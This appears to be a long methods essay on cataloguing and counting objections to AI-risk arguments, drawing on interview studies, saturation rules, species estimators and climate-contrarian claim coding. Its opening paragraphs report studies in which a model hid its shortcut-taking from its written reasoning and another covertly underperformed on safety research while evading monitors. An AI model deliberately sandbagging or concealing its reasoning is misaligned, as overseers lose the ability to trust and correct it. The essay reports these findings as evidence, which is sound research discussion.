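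AI advances since then have badly weakened the argument from current progress. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The point about creativity is also weaker. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. None of this required a robot body or a complete theory of the brain. Someone could still insist that a fully general system needs both, but would have to explain why so much intellectual work was possible without them.

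The objections about design and oversight are also weaker, though by less. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. This result counts against relying on developers never to set a harmful objective, although a bad objective in one training run is far from a catastrophe.

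OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on some safety research, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI found the problem partly by giving the model matched tasks with different descriptions. This is evidence against the claim that routine oversight will catch everything, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that careful testing catches a good deal.

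Two objections hold up almost as well now as when they were raised. One is about whether alignment has to be perfect, and the other is about whether misaligned AI would be worse than misaligned people. Both depend on how much misalignment the world can tolerate, which better AI models don't settle.

Replies to objections also go out of date. In June 2022, Gates told the Stanford audience that instrumental incentives did not arise in current systems because they were not good enough at reasoning or at operating in complex domains. That was a fair concession then, but anyone who repeats it now needs new evidence.

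The meaning of some objections depends on when someone raises them. When a researcher said "I can't see it based on current progress" in February 2022, they were talking about GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Someone who says the same thing in December 2026 is talking about much more capable systems, and could be right even if the earlier researcher was wrong. An entry should therefore record when somebody raised the objection, which systems they had in mind, and when the cataloguer last checked the verdict. Cataloguers should compare the dates of two entries containing "current" or "today's" before merging them as duplicates.

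The timing of interviews can also affect how many people raise an objection. Eleven people said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and researchers mentioned it. Gates thought the invasion had influenced this response, so fewer people might have given it a month earlier.

### How the method shaped the counts

Gates did not ask everyone the same questions. Some were added partway through, and Gates asked or skipped others depending on how interested the person seemed. Seventeen people said that they worried more about misuse of AI than about misaligned AGI, but the other 80 did not necessarily disagree, since only 29 of the 97 have any tag in that part of the discussion. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a later set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, warns readers that its own counts are minimums. Each gives the number of people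 who held a view and thought it important enough to bring up, so others may have held it too.

The interviewer can also make an objection look rare. Several researchers wanted to discuss consciousness, but Gates tried to steer them away from it, reasoning that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. That is a reasonable reply to the objection, but steering the conversation makes the interviews a poor guide to how many researchers hold it.

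The tagging had its own problems, which the project's report discloses. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of it. Gates helped and made occasional corrections, but did not check all the tags. The taggers did not work blind, so they could have known, for example, that a speaker worked on AI safety when deciding whether an ambiguous reply meant "valid". The report calls the process "somewhat haphazard" and does not measure how far two taggers agreed, as researchers who classify climate claims do. Because 83 of the 97 agreed to share anonymised transcripts, other people can repeat part of the work, but they cannot reproduce the original totals without the other 14. Severin Field later reused the shared transcripts in preparing a survey of AI experts.

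Even if every response were tagged correctly, the results would depend on how the analysts counted people who gave more than one response. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point and 55 called it valid at some point. These add up to 113, so at least 18 people called it both.

For some of its comparisons, the report counts anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the alignment argument, which puts 55 of 95 people (58 per cent) in favour. Counting anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting it would have put 58 of 95 (61 per cent) against. The same transcripts could therefore support a headline that most AI researchers accept the argument or one that most reject it. The instrumental argument also produces a majority either way. Of 91 people, 55 said "valid" at some point and 51 said "invalid", so at least 15 said both.

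Each rule suits a different purpose. A cataloguer of objections should use every "invalid", because an objection is worth recording even if the speaker later abandons it. Somebody measuring opinion needs the speaker's final view. It would be best to keep the order of the statements, so that "invalid, then valid" and "valid, then invalid" become separate categories. People in the first category may have heard a good reply, while those in the second may have thought of an objection that Gates couldn't answer.

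Gates's interviews clearly changed some of the opinions they measured. Nine of the 30 people who said that AGI would never happen also estimated when it would. Five or six months after the interviews, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

### When to stop collecting

A count of objections means little until the cataloguer knows whether more interviews would have turned up new ones. Researchers usually check this by testing for saturation, but neither *analyze transcripts* nor Gates's talk reports such a test. The 97 interviews may have been more than enough, but nobody has shown that they were.

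The best-known numbers come from public health. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, studied 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about how they discussed sex and how accurately they reported it to researchers. They coded the interviews six at a time and recorded when each code first appeared. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 had appeared by the sixth interview and 100 by the twelfth. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more, only one of which was new in substance. Of the 36 codes that applied to the most women, 35 had appeared by the twelfth interview.

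Guest and colleagues attached conditions to the figure of 12 interviews, though other researchers have often treated it as a general rule. The women they interviewed had a good deal in common, and interviewers asked all of them the same questions in the same order. If researchers keep adding questions, they get new answers, and the point of saturation keeps shifting. Gates's project fails the condition of consistent questioning for every question that Gates added late or skipped. It comes closer for the two main arguments, which nearly everybody heard.

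Understanding a code also takes more interviews than finding it. In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (2017), Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi examined 25 interviews. New issues stopped appearing after nine (code saturation), but fully understanding those issues took between 16 and 24 (meaning saturation). In *Finding a path in a methodological jungle*, a study of resilience in people with an illness, the researchers were finding few new codes after 13 interviews. But "adapting to the disease" meant coping alone for some people and using other people's help for others, so the researchers continued to 17 interviews.

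The same is true of objections to AI risk. A coder might create the code "developers will test the system" after one interview, but need many more to learn that some people mean laboratory tests before release and others mean fixing faults after the public finds them. A hidden fault that appears only after release would defeat the first plan but be only a setback for the second. Anyone who merges objections by shared reason needs meaning saturation, because the code doesn't record the reasons.

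*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a simple rule for deciding during a study when to stop interviewing. Francis and colleagues suggested analysing a first batch of, say, ten interviews and then continuing until perhaps three in a row add nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) offers a more flexible rule with three settings. The base size is the number of early interviews used to establish an initial set of codes, the run length is the number of recent interviews checked for new codes, and the threshold is the highest ratio of new codes to initial codes that still counts as saturation.

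In their worked example, the base is four interviews, the run length is two and the threshold is 5 per cent. The first four interviews produce 37 codes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more, which is 19 per cent of 37, so the interviewing continues. Interviews 6 and 7 add four, or 11 per cent. Interviews 7 and 8 add one, or 3 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the researchers can stop. They report saturation at six interviews, plus two to confirm it.

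The rule is easy to use, but it can stop the work too soon. Guest and colleagues tested it on three real sets of interviews by drawing 10,000 random resamples from each. In the two more uniform sets, the 5 per cent threshold typically stopped the count with about 80 per cent of the codes found. In the most varied set, 60 interviews with women in Kenya and South Africa, it stopped with only 62 to 71 per cent found. Even stopping only when no new codes appeared missed about a quarter or more of that set's codes. AI critics probably disagree more than the women in any of these studies did, so the rule's results for their objections are likely to be closer to those for the most varied set.

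These percentages are also too high, because the denominator counts only the codes found in the data set. Every data set therefore reaches 100 per cent by its last interview, even if another interview would have produced new codes. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* reports five studies of between 30 and 70 interviews in which researchers had found 90 per cent of the codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new code in each study came from one of the final four interviews.

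### Are there objections out there to be found?

The psychologists Braun and Clarke, who developed a widely used method of thematic analysis, object to the whole idea of saturation. In their method, researchers produce themes by interpreting what people say, rather than finding them already in the transcripts. On their view, there is therefore no fixed set of themes to exhaust, and a researcher can always see something new by reading the data again. Deciding when to stop is a judgement that nobody can make wholly in advance, and they think the term "saturation" wrongly implies that researchers discover the stopping point.

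Guest, Bunce and Johnson had already answered a similar worry in 2006. They agreed that even a small data set can be divided up in endless ways, but they were asking only how few interviews would be enough for particular analysts with a particular method and aim. If the analysts, method and aim stay fixed, the codebook can stabilise. The 2020 paper adds that its ratio neutralises differences between researchers who split codes finely and those who lump them together, because splitting raises both the numerator and the denominator.

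The second reply works only if the coder draws equally fine distinctions throughout. A tired coder who makes careful distinctions in the first four interviews but files everything under existing codes by the tenth will still reach saturation, and readers can't tell from the ratio that fatigue was the cause.

Braun and Clarke's criticism is strongest when the researcher is interpreting somebody's experience. A catalogue of objections has a more limited aim, and two people can apply the same-reason rule to the same passage and argue about the result. But the number of objections still depends on the rule. Researchers who claim saturation should therefore name the codebook they used, because the claim may not hold under a new one.

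### Estimating what nobody has mentioned yet

Statisticians who sample animals to count species also have to estimate how many species they missed. Two of their estimators use the rarest items in the sample, such as species seen only once, and both also work for objections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cataloguer has collected 300 mentions of 40 different objections, counting each person at most once for each objection. Twelve objections have come up once and six have come up twice. The Good-Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the sample's coverage, the share of all mentions in the wider population that belong to objections already on the list:

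coverage = 1 − (objections heard once ÷ total mentions) = 1 − 12/300 = 96 per cent

This works because each of the 300 mentions can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 299. For 12 of them, the objection doesn't appear among the others, so the next mention should have about a 4 per cent chance of being a new objection.

That sounds like an almost complete catalogue. But the Chao1 estimator, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many different objections are still missing:

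unseen objections ≥ (heard once)² ÷ (2 × heard twice) = 12²/(2 × 6) = 12

There are probably at least 52 objections, and the catalogue has at most about 77 per cent of them. The two results are compatible because the missing objections are rare. If 12 objections share 4 per cent of all mentions, each accounts on average for about one mention in 300. Somebody testing the core argument still needs to consider them, although a speaker can safely ignore most of them.

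The Chao1 formula assumes that each objection is mentioned at random, at its own rate. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the square of the expected number heard once is at most twice the expected number heard twice multiplied by the expected number never heard. Dividing by twice the expected number heard twice gives a minimum for the number never heard. This minimum is close to the true number if all the objections are equally common, and too low if some are much rarer than others, as they surely are. It is also only an estimate, and a version that corrects for bias in small samples gives 12 × 11/(2 × 7), or about nine.

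The estimate of unseen objections is sensitive to how coders merge objections. If a second coder decides that three of the 12 objections heard once are rewordings of common ones, nine remain, coverage rises to 97 per cent, and the estimate falls from 12 to about seven. Three merging decisions can therefore cut the estimate by nearly half, which supports Braun and Clarke's suspicion of neat numbers.

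Gates's data show the same effect. *analyze transcripts* sorts the comments that 28 people made about AI policy into 12 tags, with 56 mentions in total. One tag has a single mention and two tags have two each. Good-Turing estimates coverage at 98 per cent, and Chao1 estimates that a quarter of a tag is unseen. The list probably looks nearly complete because tags as broad as "we need regulation" can cover almost any new remark. It would be surprising if 28 people had said nearly everything there is to say about AI policy. For miscellaneous comments, the report prints only the tags applied to at least three people, so it omits the counts of tags used once or twice, which the estimators need. A cataloguer should publish the objections heard once or twice, even if they look too rare to matter.

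Both estimators also assume that people raise objections independently and that the next source will resemble the earlier ones. Copying breaks the first assumption. If 20 people repeat an objection from the same podcast, the estimators treat their mentions as 20 independent chances to hear something new, and so overstate coverage.

The second assumption limits what any number of interviews with conference authors can establish. If one conference author in a hundred would raise an objection, the chance that none of 97 randomly chosen authors mentions it is 0.99 to the power of 97, or about 38 per cent. If only lawyers would think of it, the chance is close to 100 per cent, and interviewing another thousand conference authors would barely reduce it. Guest, Bunce and Johnson suggested choosing perhaps 12 people from each group for studies that compare groups. A cataloguer of AI objections could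 begin with 12 each of economists, philosophers, officials and members of the public, then run the estimators separately for each group and keep interviewing the groups in which many objections have been heard only once.

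## Coding climate-contrarian claims

One person did most of the tagging of Gates's interviews, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. Researchers who study opposition to climate science have put far more work into coding claims than any of the AI projects described so far, and they have published their failures along with their successes.

The main project for coding climate-contrarian claims is CARDS (Computer-Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism), which Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, began in 2017. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) used it to search 255,449 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs for contrarian claims, meaning those that go against mainstream views on climate science or policy. The documents contained 174 million words,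 so people coded a sample of paragraphs to train a program to classify the rest.

### From a list of myths to a codebook

Coan and colleagues based the first draft of their codebook on Skeptical Science's list of climate myths. They sorted the myths under three headings from earlier research (the world isn't warming, people aren't causing it, the effects won't be bad), then added one heading for attacks on climate policy and another for attacks on climate science and scientists.

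A borrowed list has the same gaps as its source, so three of the authors tested the draft on real documents. They took a random sample of 50 documents, containing about 800 paragraphs, and coded every paragraph at the most detailed level. After discussing each decision, they added missing claims, merged overlapping ones and rewrote unclear instructions. They repeated this with new samples until they considered the codebook "sufficiently stable". They made that judgement without a stated threshold, which a saturation rule would have.

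The finished codebook has five main categories, divided into 27 sub-claims and 49 narrower claims. Under "Global warming is not happening", for example, one code covers the claim that ice isn't melting and another covers the claim that the weather is cold. The researchers wanted each code to cover a claim specific enough to rebut, which is close to the test of whether one reply answers two objections.

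Coders recorded which claim a paragraph made, not whether it was true. Some of the claims are true or at least reasonable. For example, it may well be cold somewhere today, climate models are uncertain, and many people who accept climate science think carbon capture is unproven. If the codebook had included only false claims, coders would have had to decide whether carbon capture would work before they could classify a paragraph about it.

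Because of this neutrality, a climate scientist's remark that models are uncertain can get the same code as a blogger's use of that point to dismiss the whole field. Coan and colleagues warned that their program could not yet tell mainstream statements from contrarian ones, and they used it only on text from known contrarian sources. Cataloguers of AI objections can't rely on choosing text by its source, because defenders of the core argument, such as MIRI, publish objections too.

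A written rule can deal with cases like this. For *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) sorted the sources that two online encyclopedias cite into eight categories, which they chose after comparing schemes proposed by four language models. Trial coding showed that a CNN report on YouTube could count as journalism or as user-generated content, so they added a rule that the nature of the cited work overrides the site that hosts it. A codebook for AI objections needs a similar rule for quoted objections, perhaps that a passage counts only if its author endorses the objection or attributes it to somebody who does.

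### A pilot that failed

Coan and colleagues first tested their coding procedure on 60 undergraduates. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The highest kappa for any category was 0.30. The students then wrote essays about what they had found difficult.

The researchers replaced the students' single menu of 82 claims with three shorter menus, one for each level of the codebook, and coders did better with these. They also found that the task required a good knowledge of climate science, so they recruited 30 volunteers from the team that writes and edits Skeptical Science's scientific content.

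The volunteers watched a training video, did a practice exercise and coded 120 "gold standard" paragraphs, for which the researchers already had the right answers. Each of the five main categories had 20 paragraphs, and another 20 contained no contrarian claim. Each volunteer then coded randomly chosen paragraphs one at a time, without seeing who had written them. At least three people coded every paragraph. A volunteer who couldn't classify a paragraph could choose "Unable to decide", which returned it to the pool.

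Average accuracy on the gold-standard paragraphs that contained a claim ranged from 0.86 (for attacks on climate science and the climate movement) to 0.97. It was 0.50 on the paragraphs without a claim.

The volunteers' high accuracy doesn't show how much the changes made after the pilot helped, because it measured agreement with an answer key, while the students' kappa measured agreement with one another. The volunteers also came from the website whose list had supplied the first draft of the codebook. They may have done well because they knew the science, or because they had learned to read contrarian writing in the same way as the people who wrote the answers.

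### Paragraphs with nothing in them

The 0.50 matters because most paragraphs contain no contrarian claim. Much of the text is background, even in polemical articles. In the first phase of the main study, the volunteers coded 31,000 random paragraphs and found no explicit claim in 93 per cent of them.

Suppose that 70 of 1,000 random paragraphs contain a claim and 930 do not. A coder who is right about 94 per cent of the claims, roughly the average for the five categories, will code 66 of the 70 correctly. If the same coder is right about only half of the paragraphs without a claim, 465 of them will be coded as containing one. About seven in eight of the claims in the results would then be false positives.

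The volunteers can't have done that badly on ordinary text. If they had seen claims in half of all paragraphs that contained none, they could hardly have reported that 93 per cent of the random sample had no claim. The 20 gold-standard paragraphs without a claim were probably much harder than average, and 20 is too few to draw many conclusions about the thousands of ordinary paragraphs that coders meet in practice.

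But even a small error rate matters when claims are scarce. A coder who wrongly finds a claim in 2 per cent of empty paragraphs will add about 19 false claims to the 66 real ones. Taking the majority view of three coders would remove most of these. If the three make mistakes independently, at least two will wrongly find a claim in only about 0.1 per cent of empty paragraphs, or about one of the 930. A majority vote wouldn't help if each coder had an error rate of 50 per cent, and it helps much less if some paragraphs mislead everybody, as sarcastic ones might.

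Random sampling also produced too few examples of several categories to train a program. A claim that appears in one paragraph in 2,000 will appear about 15 times in 31,000 paragraphs, and Coan and colleagues dropped any claim with fewer than 50 training examples. To find more, they used a topic model, a program that groups texts by their vocabulary, to pick out 30,000 paragraphs that were more likely to contain claims, rather than enlarging the random sample. The share of paragraphs with a claim rose from 7 to 32 per cent, so the same amount of reading produced more than four times as many examples.

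Targeted samples exaggerate how common claims are, so anyone who wants to count claims still needs the random sample. The topic model also requires a rough idea of which claims to look for, so it may miss a claim that nobody has listed yet. A cataloguer of AI objections could search transcripts for words like "unplug" and "off switch" to collect different versions of a known objection, but should also read some random passages.

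Dropping the rarest claims made sense for CARDS, which was designed to monitor misinformation on a large scale, but it would be a bad policy for testing the core argument for AI risk.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is a poor guide to reliability when a code is rare. Suppose two people read 100 passages and decide whether each contains the off-switch objection. Both say yes to 5 passages and no to 85, and each says yes to 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90 of the 100 passages, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them coded as yes.

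However, each of them said yes to only 10 passages. Two people who handed out 10 yeses each at random would both say yes to about 1 passage in 100 (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no to 81 (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82 per cent of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

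Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two judgements drawn at random from all 200 (20 yeses and 180 noes) would differ about 18.1 per cent of the time, which is the expected disagreement. The coders actually differed on 10 per cent of passages, so alpha is 1 − 10/18.1, or about 0.45. With two coders the measures usually come out close together, but alpha also works with three or more coders, missing data, and ratings on a scale.

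Some researchers think both measures are too harsh on rare codes. Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023) preferred Gwet's AC1 in *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, which estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no code, AC1 doubles the product of the overall shares of yeses and noes, so chance agreement in the example is only 18 per cent. The table compares the example with a case in which yes and no are equally common.

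| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 5 | 45 |
| Both say no | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

For a catalogue of objections, the low figures in the first column are more informative. At least one coder found the off-switch objection in 15 passages, but both found it in only 5 of those. This disagreement is a concern for anyone counting how often people raise the objection, no matter how well the coders agreed on the passages where it was absent.

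The best-known scale for interpreting kappa, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, describes agreement up to 0.20 as slight, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial and above that as almost perfect. On this scale, agreement in the CARDS pilot was slight. Krippendorff is stricter and asks for an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, and as the table shows, the same number of disagreements can rate as "moderate" or at the top of "substantial" depending on how common the code is.

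Agreement also falls when a code combines several decisions. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026), two language models coded posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Kappa was 0.72 for whether a post spoke for AI agents as a group, but 0.37 for whether it made a "strong claim", which required speaking for the group and meeting at least two of three further conditions. The second model was stricter, confirming 19 of the 50 strong claims that the first had found and adding none.

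The same-reason rule for merging objections also requires coders to decide both which premise somebody denies and why. If two coders agree on the premise in 90 per cent of passages and on the reason in 80 per cent, and the two kinds of disagreement are independent, they will agree on both in only 72 per cent. Coding the premise and the reason in separate columns at least shows which decision causes more of the disagreement.

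### The case against counting agreement

Many qualitative researchers dislike measuring agreement between coders. Haman (2026) notes in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that some question whether such agreement is necessary or even appropriate in their field. Braun and Clarke reject reliability scores because two careful readers can understand an interview differently without either being wrong. They reject saturation for much the same reason.

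Some evidence supports this view. Haman cites research in which people kept disagreeing about what a text implied even after they were given more context and more ratings were collected. High agreement can also be easy to reach. Coders who train together may learn one another's habits, and the easiest way to raise kappa is to replace subtle codes with shallow ones, such as whether a passage contains the word "unplug", on which two people will agree almost perfectly.

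These are good reasons not to demand a high kappa from a researcher who is interpreting a few interviews in depth. They are less persuasive when the researcher publishes counts. Reporting that 40 people raised an objection encourages readers to rely on that number, but if another team with the same codebook would have counted 20, the number depends as much on the coders as on the objectors. This is a problem even if some passages have more than one correct reading. Where coders persistently disagree, the catalogue can report that two out of three found the objection.

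Low agreement between coders also helps find faults in the codebook. The CARDS coders had trouble separating the claim that the climate movement is unreliable from the claim that climate change is a conspiracy, so Coan and colleagues combined the two before training their program.

The worry about shallow codes is harder to answer, but one compromise is to measure agreement on the simple part of the task and interpret the rest. Jacques and Dunlap (2025), in *Foundations of climate change denial*, read 108 books that reject climate science and first recorded which of four broad kinds of denial each book contained. Nine people tested the rules on 13 passages and reached a kappa of 0.892, far above the CARDS pilot, though with only four categories and very few passages. Jacques and Dunlap then read the pages around each denial to work out the author's reasons, developing the codes for this stage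 from the text.

For objections to AI risk, the first stage could code the premise that an objection denies, and the second could code the reason it gives. But cataloguers merge objections based on their reasons, so the final list would still depend on the second stage, which nobody had tested. Publishing the quotations behind each merger would let critics check it.

### Speeches in Congress

Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) revised the codebook in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* to study three decades of US congressional speeches. The original researchers had built it from the writing of think tanks and bloggers, without much attention to policy details. Its weakest category was "Climate solutions won't work", which was a problem because politicians talk about solutions a great deal.

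The revision expands that category and moves support for fossil fuels into a new one, since a person can want more gas drilling without believing that wind power will fail. It also separates attacks on climate science from attacks on scientists and campaigners. A codebook for AI objections developed on machine learning researchers would probably need similar changes before being applied to legislators, who talk more about jobs, China and regulation.

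The revised scheme also allows several codes for one passage. In 2021 coders chose one claim per paragraph, and the researchers discarded paragraphs flagged as containing more than one before training the program. The loss was serious because such paragraphs are, according to Coan and colleagues, "the rule, not the exception". In their example, one long sentence from a speech receives four codes. The speaker says that the country has plenty of gas offshore, that people need it to keep warm, that it would bring good industrial jobs, and that the energy bill puts such jobs at risk. *ClimateCheck 2026*, a competition for automated fact-checking systems, reused the CARDS codes in the same way, with a separate code for claims that match none of them.

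People who argue about AI also give several reasons at once. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to code 57,419 posts from a campaign to stop OpenAI from retiring its model GPT-4o. Only 40 per cent of the posts gave an explicit reason, and 63 per cent of those received two reason codes, the maximum allowed. Wu also left 23 per cent of posts without a theme instead of forcing them into one of the eight on the list. A catalogue of objections should report how many of its statements give no reason.

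Coan and colleagues adapted a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the speeches. They collected 1,691 example passages, including many that resembled contrarian claims but made the opposite point, because the 2021 program had tended to confuse the two. They gave a larger model each passage with its correct codes, and it wrote out reasoning that led to those codes as if it had not seen them. They then trained the small model on this reasoning, and adding 100 passages from Congress improved it further.

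The result was scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's codes that are right) and recall (the share of the right codes that the program finds). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a program scores low if either is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18. The trained model scored 0.852, against 0.506 for the same model without training. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much larger model, scored 0.881 with no special training but cost about ten times as much to run.

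The score of 0.852 depends on the quality of the human codes behind it. Twelve current or former research assistants, who had all taken a semester-long class on climate obstruction, coded 2,151 paragraphs, with at least three people coding each one. Their raw agreement was 79.8 per cent and their alpha was 0.501, well below Krippendorff's minimum. One expert then settled the 510 paragraphs they had disagreed on, nearly a quarter of the total. This was sensible, but it made one person's judgement the standard for every disputed paragraph, and it did not correct any paragraph that all its coders had misread in the same way.

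### Language models as coders

Early results with language models were respectable. In 2023, Chew and colleagues had GPT-3.5 code 100 CARDS passages. Its agreement with the original coding was 0.59 on Gwet's AC1, and a member of their team scored 0.65. The model took 4 seconds per passage, compared with 144 for the person.

Models have improved a great deal since then and now code clear cases very accurately. Haman tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research into five categories, including praise, critique and sarcasm. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97 to 99 per cent of the time and could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But Haman kept only posts on which three leading models all agreed, which removed the borderline cases that human coders argue about.

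Results differ with harder codebooks. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five language models and three trained people apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. They measured overlap as the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number either had used. The overlap averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. Most studies would have concluded from these figures alone that the models were worse.

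Liu and colleagues then showed pairs of codings to an independent expert who didn't know which came from a person. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, choosing the person's coding 265 times and the model's 250 times. The choice of model mattered more, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 59 per cent of its comparisons with people and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 winning 37 per cent.

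The expert's verdicts also varied by code. In cases where only the people or only the models had applied the code for help pitched at different levels of ability, the expert endorsed 86 per cent of the people's uses and 27 per cent of the models'. In the equivalent cases for questions that encourage inquiry, the expert endorsed 23 per cent of the people's uses and 65 per cent of the models'. On several codes the people had agreed fairly well with one another, but the expert thought they were all applying the code too narrowly. One expert's judgement isn't enough to show that the people were wrong, but the study does show that coders can share a mistake that agreement scores don't reveal.

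Models can share mistakes too, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent coders. All five models agreed on some codes that people rejected, and when all five applied a code, human coders had also applied it only 63 per cent of the time.

The most relevant test for a catalogue of objections is whether models can code people's reasons. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) asked people who were weighing major life decisions why they had dwelt on some considerations more than others, and one researcher sorted the answers into nine kinds of reason. Four small language models then applied the same categories. Agreement between each model and the researcher, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, and the highest agreement between two models was 0.58. Larger models might do better, but people's reasons are evidently harder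 to code than praise and sarcasm.

Even good coding can lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that the best models in its tests led researchers to a wrong statistical conclusion about one time in three. The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed closely. By trying several models and a handful of differently worded prompts, a researcher could get almost any result they wanted. The tests used 2025 models, but researchers using later ones will still be tempted to choose a convenient prompt. Someone who plans to rank objections by frequency should choose the model and prompt before seeing the ranking, then check whether a second model puts the same objections at the top.

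Liu and colleagues' blind comparison would be fairly easy to copy. A person and a model could each code the same 200 passages from AI debates, and a third reader could judge their disagreements without knowing which codes came from the model. If the model applied only some of the codes well, people could handle the rest.

### Refuted claims and open ones

Scientists have refuted most claims that deny climate change, while many objections to arguments for AI risk remain unresolved. This difference limits how much of the CARDS method applies to those objections.

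A later team checked whether the claims were sound, which the CARDS coders had ignored. Ruby Flack began the work as a student thesis, and BaerbelW and Cook (2026) summarise it in *New Publication*. The team wrote out a typical version of each claim as an argument, added any unstated premise it needed, and looked for fallacies. They found a fallacy in an unstated premise in 91 per cent of the claims they analysed. For instance, someone who says that global warming can't be happening because it is cold today is assuming that a warming world has no cold days.

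A fallacy in the typical version of an argument doesn't prove that its conclusion is false. Claims about climate policy also depend partly on values. On the physical science, critics of denial can point to decades of measurements, but nobody has measured how a highly superhuman AI system behaves.

In a climate myth, the hidden premise is usually the mistake, so finding it gives the critic a rebuttal. Looking for hidden premises in objections to AI risk is still worthwhile, but it gives researchers questions to investigate instead. For example, "We can always turn it off" assumes that the system won't be able to stop people from using the switch, which is unsettled for future systems. The same search would probably turn up unsettled premises in the core argument for AI risk as well.

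The difference also affects who should do the coding. CARDS could recruit its volunteers from a website that debunks the claims being coded, and few climate scientists would complain. If MIRI's staff coded objections to AI risk, critics could reasonably suspect them of filing strong objections under weak headings. A better team would include knowledgeable people on both sides of the core argument. The researchers could then compare how often coders agree within each camp and between camps. If sceptics usually agree with each other, and believers do too, but sceptics and believers often disagree, the wording of the codes probably favours one side.

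In the Congress study, one expert on climate misinformation made the final decision on disputed passages. For AI objections, two experts with opposite views of the risk could settle disputes together. They would only have to agree on what an objection's author meant, not on whether the objection is correct.

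## Ranking climate objections by how often they appear

Once coders have labelled a set of passages, the easiest way to rank the objections is to count how often each label appears. Skeptical Science, the website whose list of myths became the first draft of the CARDS codebook, ranks climate objections this way.

### How the site counts

John Cook began the site in early 2007 as a private database of answers to sceptical relatives. As Winkler and Cook recall in *The story of Skeptical Science*, he didn't want to lose arguments with his father-in-law. He put the database online that July.

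Whenever Cook read a sceptical article online, he saved it and recorded which arguments it used. The site counts the articles that use each argument and lists the most common arguments first. An article that uses two arguments, such as that the sun is causing global warming and that climate models are unreliable, counts once towards each. Readers can submit articles through a form.

At first Cook looked for every sceptical article he could find. Later he skipped blog posts that only copied text from other pages and indexed the originals instead. He warned that the database was "by no means comprehensive".

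Skeptical Science's *Global Warming & Climate Change Myths* now has 252 entries, each with a short reply. Entries are sorted by "recent popularity" by default, and the top three are "Climate's changed before", "It's the sun" and "It's not bad". Readers can also sort the list by topic or use fixed numbers. An objection keeps its fixed number when its rank changes. Any catalogue of AI objections should also use fixed numbers, so that a citation of "objection 12" always refers to the same objection.

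### The case for counting

Someone who has to answer an audience can't prepare for 252 objections, but counting how often each one appears shows which are likely to come up. Counting also takes little effort, and people who disagree about whether an objection is any good can still agree on how many articles contain it. Experts may badly misjudge what other people find persuasive, and a count can correct those mistakes.

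The objections sceptics raise in articles aren't always the ones other people want answered. Since 2017 the site has also been able to track daily views of each rebuttal, and some get more than 20,000 views a month. An objection common in opinion columns may not be troubling many readers if its rebuttal gets few views, while one that rarely appears in articles may be spreading through conversation or video if its rebuttal gets many. A speaker would want both article counts and view counts, although neither shows how many people believe the objection.

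### Distortions in the count

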